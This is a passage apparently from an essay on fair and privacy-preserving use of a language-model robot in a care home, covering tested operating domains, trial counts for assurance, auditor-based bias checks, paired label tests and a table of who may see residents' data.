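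A filter can disguise discrimination. Suppose someone orders the robot to serve the Muslims last, and the filter changes this to "serve seats 4 and 9 last". The planner then can't detect the discrimination. So the filter must check for unjustified orders about a group before rewriting them, and the home should keep the original wording where the planner can't read it.

### Keeping the robot to tested settings

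Azeem and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested was safe for general-purpose use on a robot. They suggest that robots might have to stay within "operational design domains", settings in which someone has validated them. In automated driving, where the term is common, a domain might be motorways in dry weather. For a care robot, it might be carrying trays on the ground floor and responding to 20 fixed requests. The robot's planner may still receive residents' attributes, but it can choose only among tested actions.

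Thorough testing takes a lot of work. If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95 per cent confidence. After 20 faultless trials that is 14 per cent, and it takes 299 to get below 1 per cent. A home that wanted this assurance for four tasks, five levels of mobility and three kinds of speech would have 60 combinations and need 17,940 trials. Simulation could replace some of them, but a new version of the language model might make it necessary to start again.

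The restriction can exclude people. If nobody has tested the robot with slow speakers, the man who had a stroke is outside its domain, and the robot must refuse his requests. The home would then be denying him a service because the tests left out people like him. The home should include such residents in the trials before the robot starts work, or give them an equally good alternative until they have been included.

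### Checking for discrimination when the robot lacks the attribute

To find out whether Muslim residents wait longer than others, somebody has to know who is Muslim. In a home with 100 residents, suppose the ten Muslims wait an average of 13 minutes for the robot and the other 90 wait 3. The overall average is 4 minutes, which looks fine. The ten-minute gap appears only when someone sorts the waiting times by religion. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of fairness methods for incomplete data that the usual group comparisons require such information.

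Guessing religion from proxies is a poor substitute for knowing it. Suppose the home guesses from their names that ten residents are Muslim, but only six are. Those ten wait an average of 9 minutes and everyone else waits 3.4, so the gap appears to be 5.6 minutes instead of 10. Guessing can also exaggerate the gap, for example if the robot delays everyone with a certain kind of name, whatever their religion.

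The home can run the check without giving the robot the attributes by appointing a separate auditor. The robot logs each request with the resident's random number and the waiting time. A file that the robot can't access links these numbers to each resident's religion, disability and gender. The auditor combines the log and the file, and gives managers only the averages for each group. Under EU rules on bias testing, the auditor would probably have to work within the home's organisation, because no other party may receive the data.

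In a home with only one Muslim resident, even months of such comparisons won't show whether her religion is the reason for a difference, but an operator with several homes could combine their results.

Paired tests can isolate the effect of a label by changing nothing else in a set of invented requests, as Azeem and colleagues did. The result is

share changed = pairs that led to different actions ÷ all pairs.

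Wang and colleagues describe a similar measure, the Unfairness Score. The home should also run identical requests twice, because many models can respond differently to the same request by chance. If 6 per cent of identical pairs and 10 per cent of altered pairs lead to different actions, the label probably accounts for only about 4 of those 10 percentage points. Even if none of 300 altered pairs leads to a different action, the true rate could be 1 per cent, or five decisions a day for a robot that makes 500. For some tasks the action should change with the label, so the home should write down the right answers before the test.

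Paired tests of the planner can't find every problem. If speech recognition misses the slow speaker's request, the planner never receives it, and changing a label will make no difference. His long waits would show up only in the auditor's comparison, so the home needs both checks.

### An access list for the care home

The list below describes needs, limits access by purpose and gives the resident control. The robot is not given the slow speaker's diagnosis, and it learns the woman's religion only if she chooses to tell it. The manufacturer and any remote operators see none of these facts unless the resident agrees. The last column covers only the copies used by the robot and the auditor, since the law may require the home to keep its own care records longer.

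| Task | Fact needed | Source of the fact | Who can see it | When it is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supper during Ramadan | Tray number, room and time | Kitchen, after asking the woman about her plans | Kitchen staff and delivery software | After each delivery |
| Medicine reminders | Today's approved times | Doctor or pharmacist | Nurses and reminder software | At the end of the day |
| Helping the wheelchair user dress | Whether he can stand, his stronger side and the order of steps | Physiotherapist, with his own corrections | Carers and dressing software | When he is dressed |
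| Helping the woman dress | Female carers only; no stored images without her headscarf | The woman | Carers, dressing software and camera controls | When she changes her wishes or leaves |
| Listening to the slow speaker | Wait 15 seconds | His measured pauses, which he or a nurse can correct | Nurses and speech timer | When a new measurement replaces it |
| Noticing a possible new stroke | How he normally speaks | Recordings made with his agreement | Nurses and alarm software | When nurses update the record or he withdraws his agreement |
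| Conversation with the woman | What she asks the robot to remember about her mosque | The woman | The woman and conversation software | When she deletes it, or after 90 days unless she renews it |
| Checking for discrimination | Religion, disability, gender and waiting times | Care records and the robot's log | Auditor; managers see only group averages | When the home has corrected any bias, or earlier if the retention period ends |
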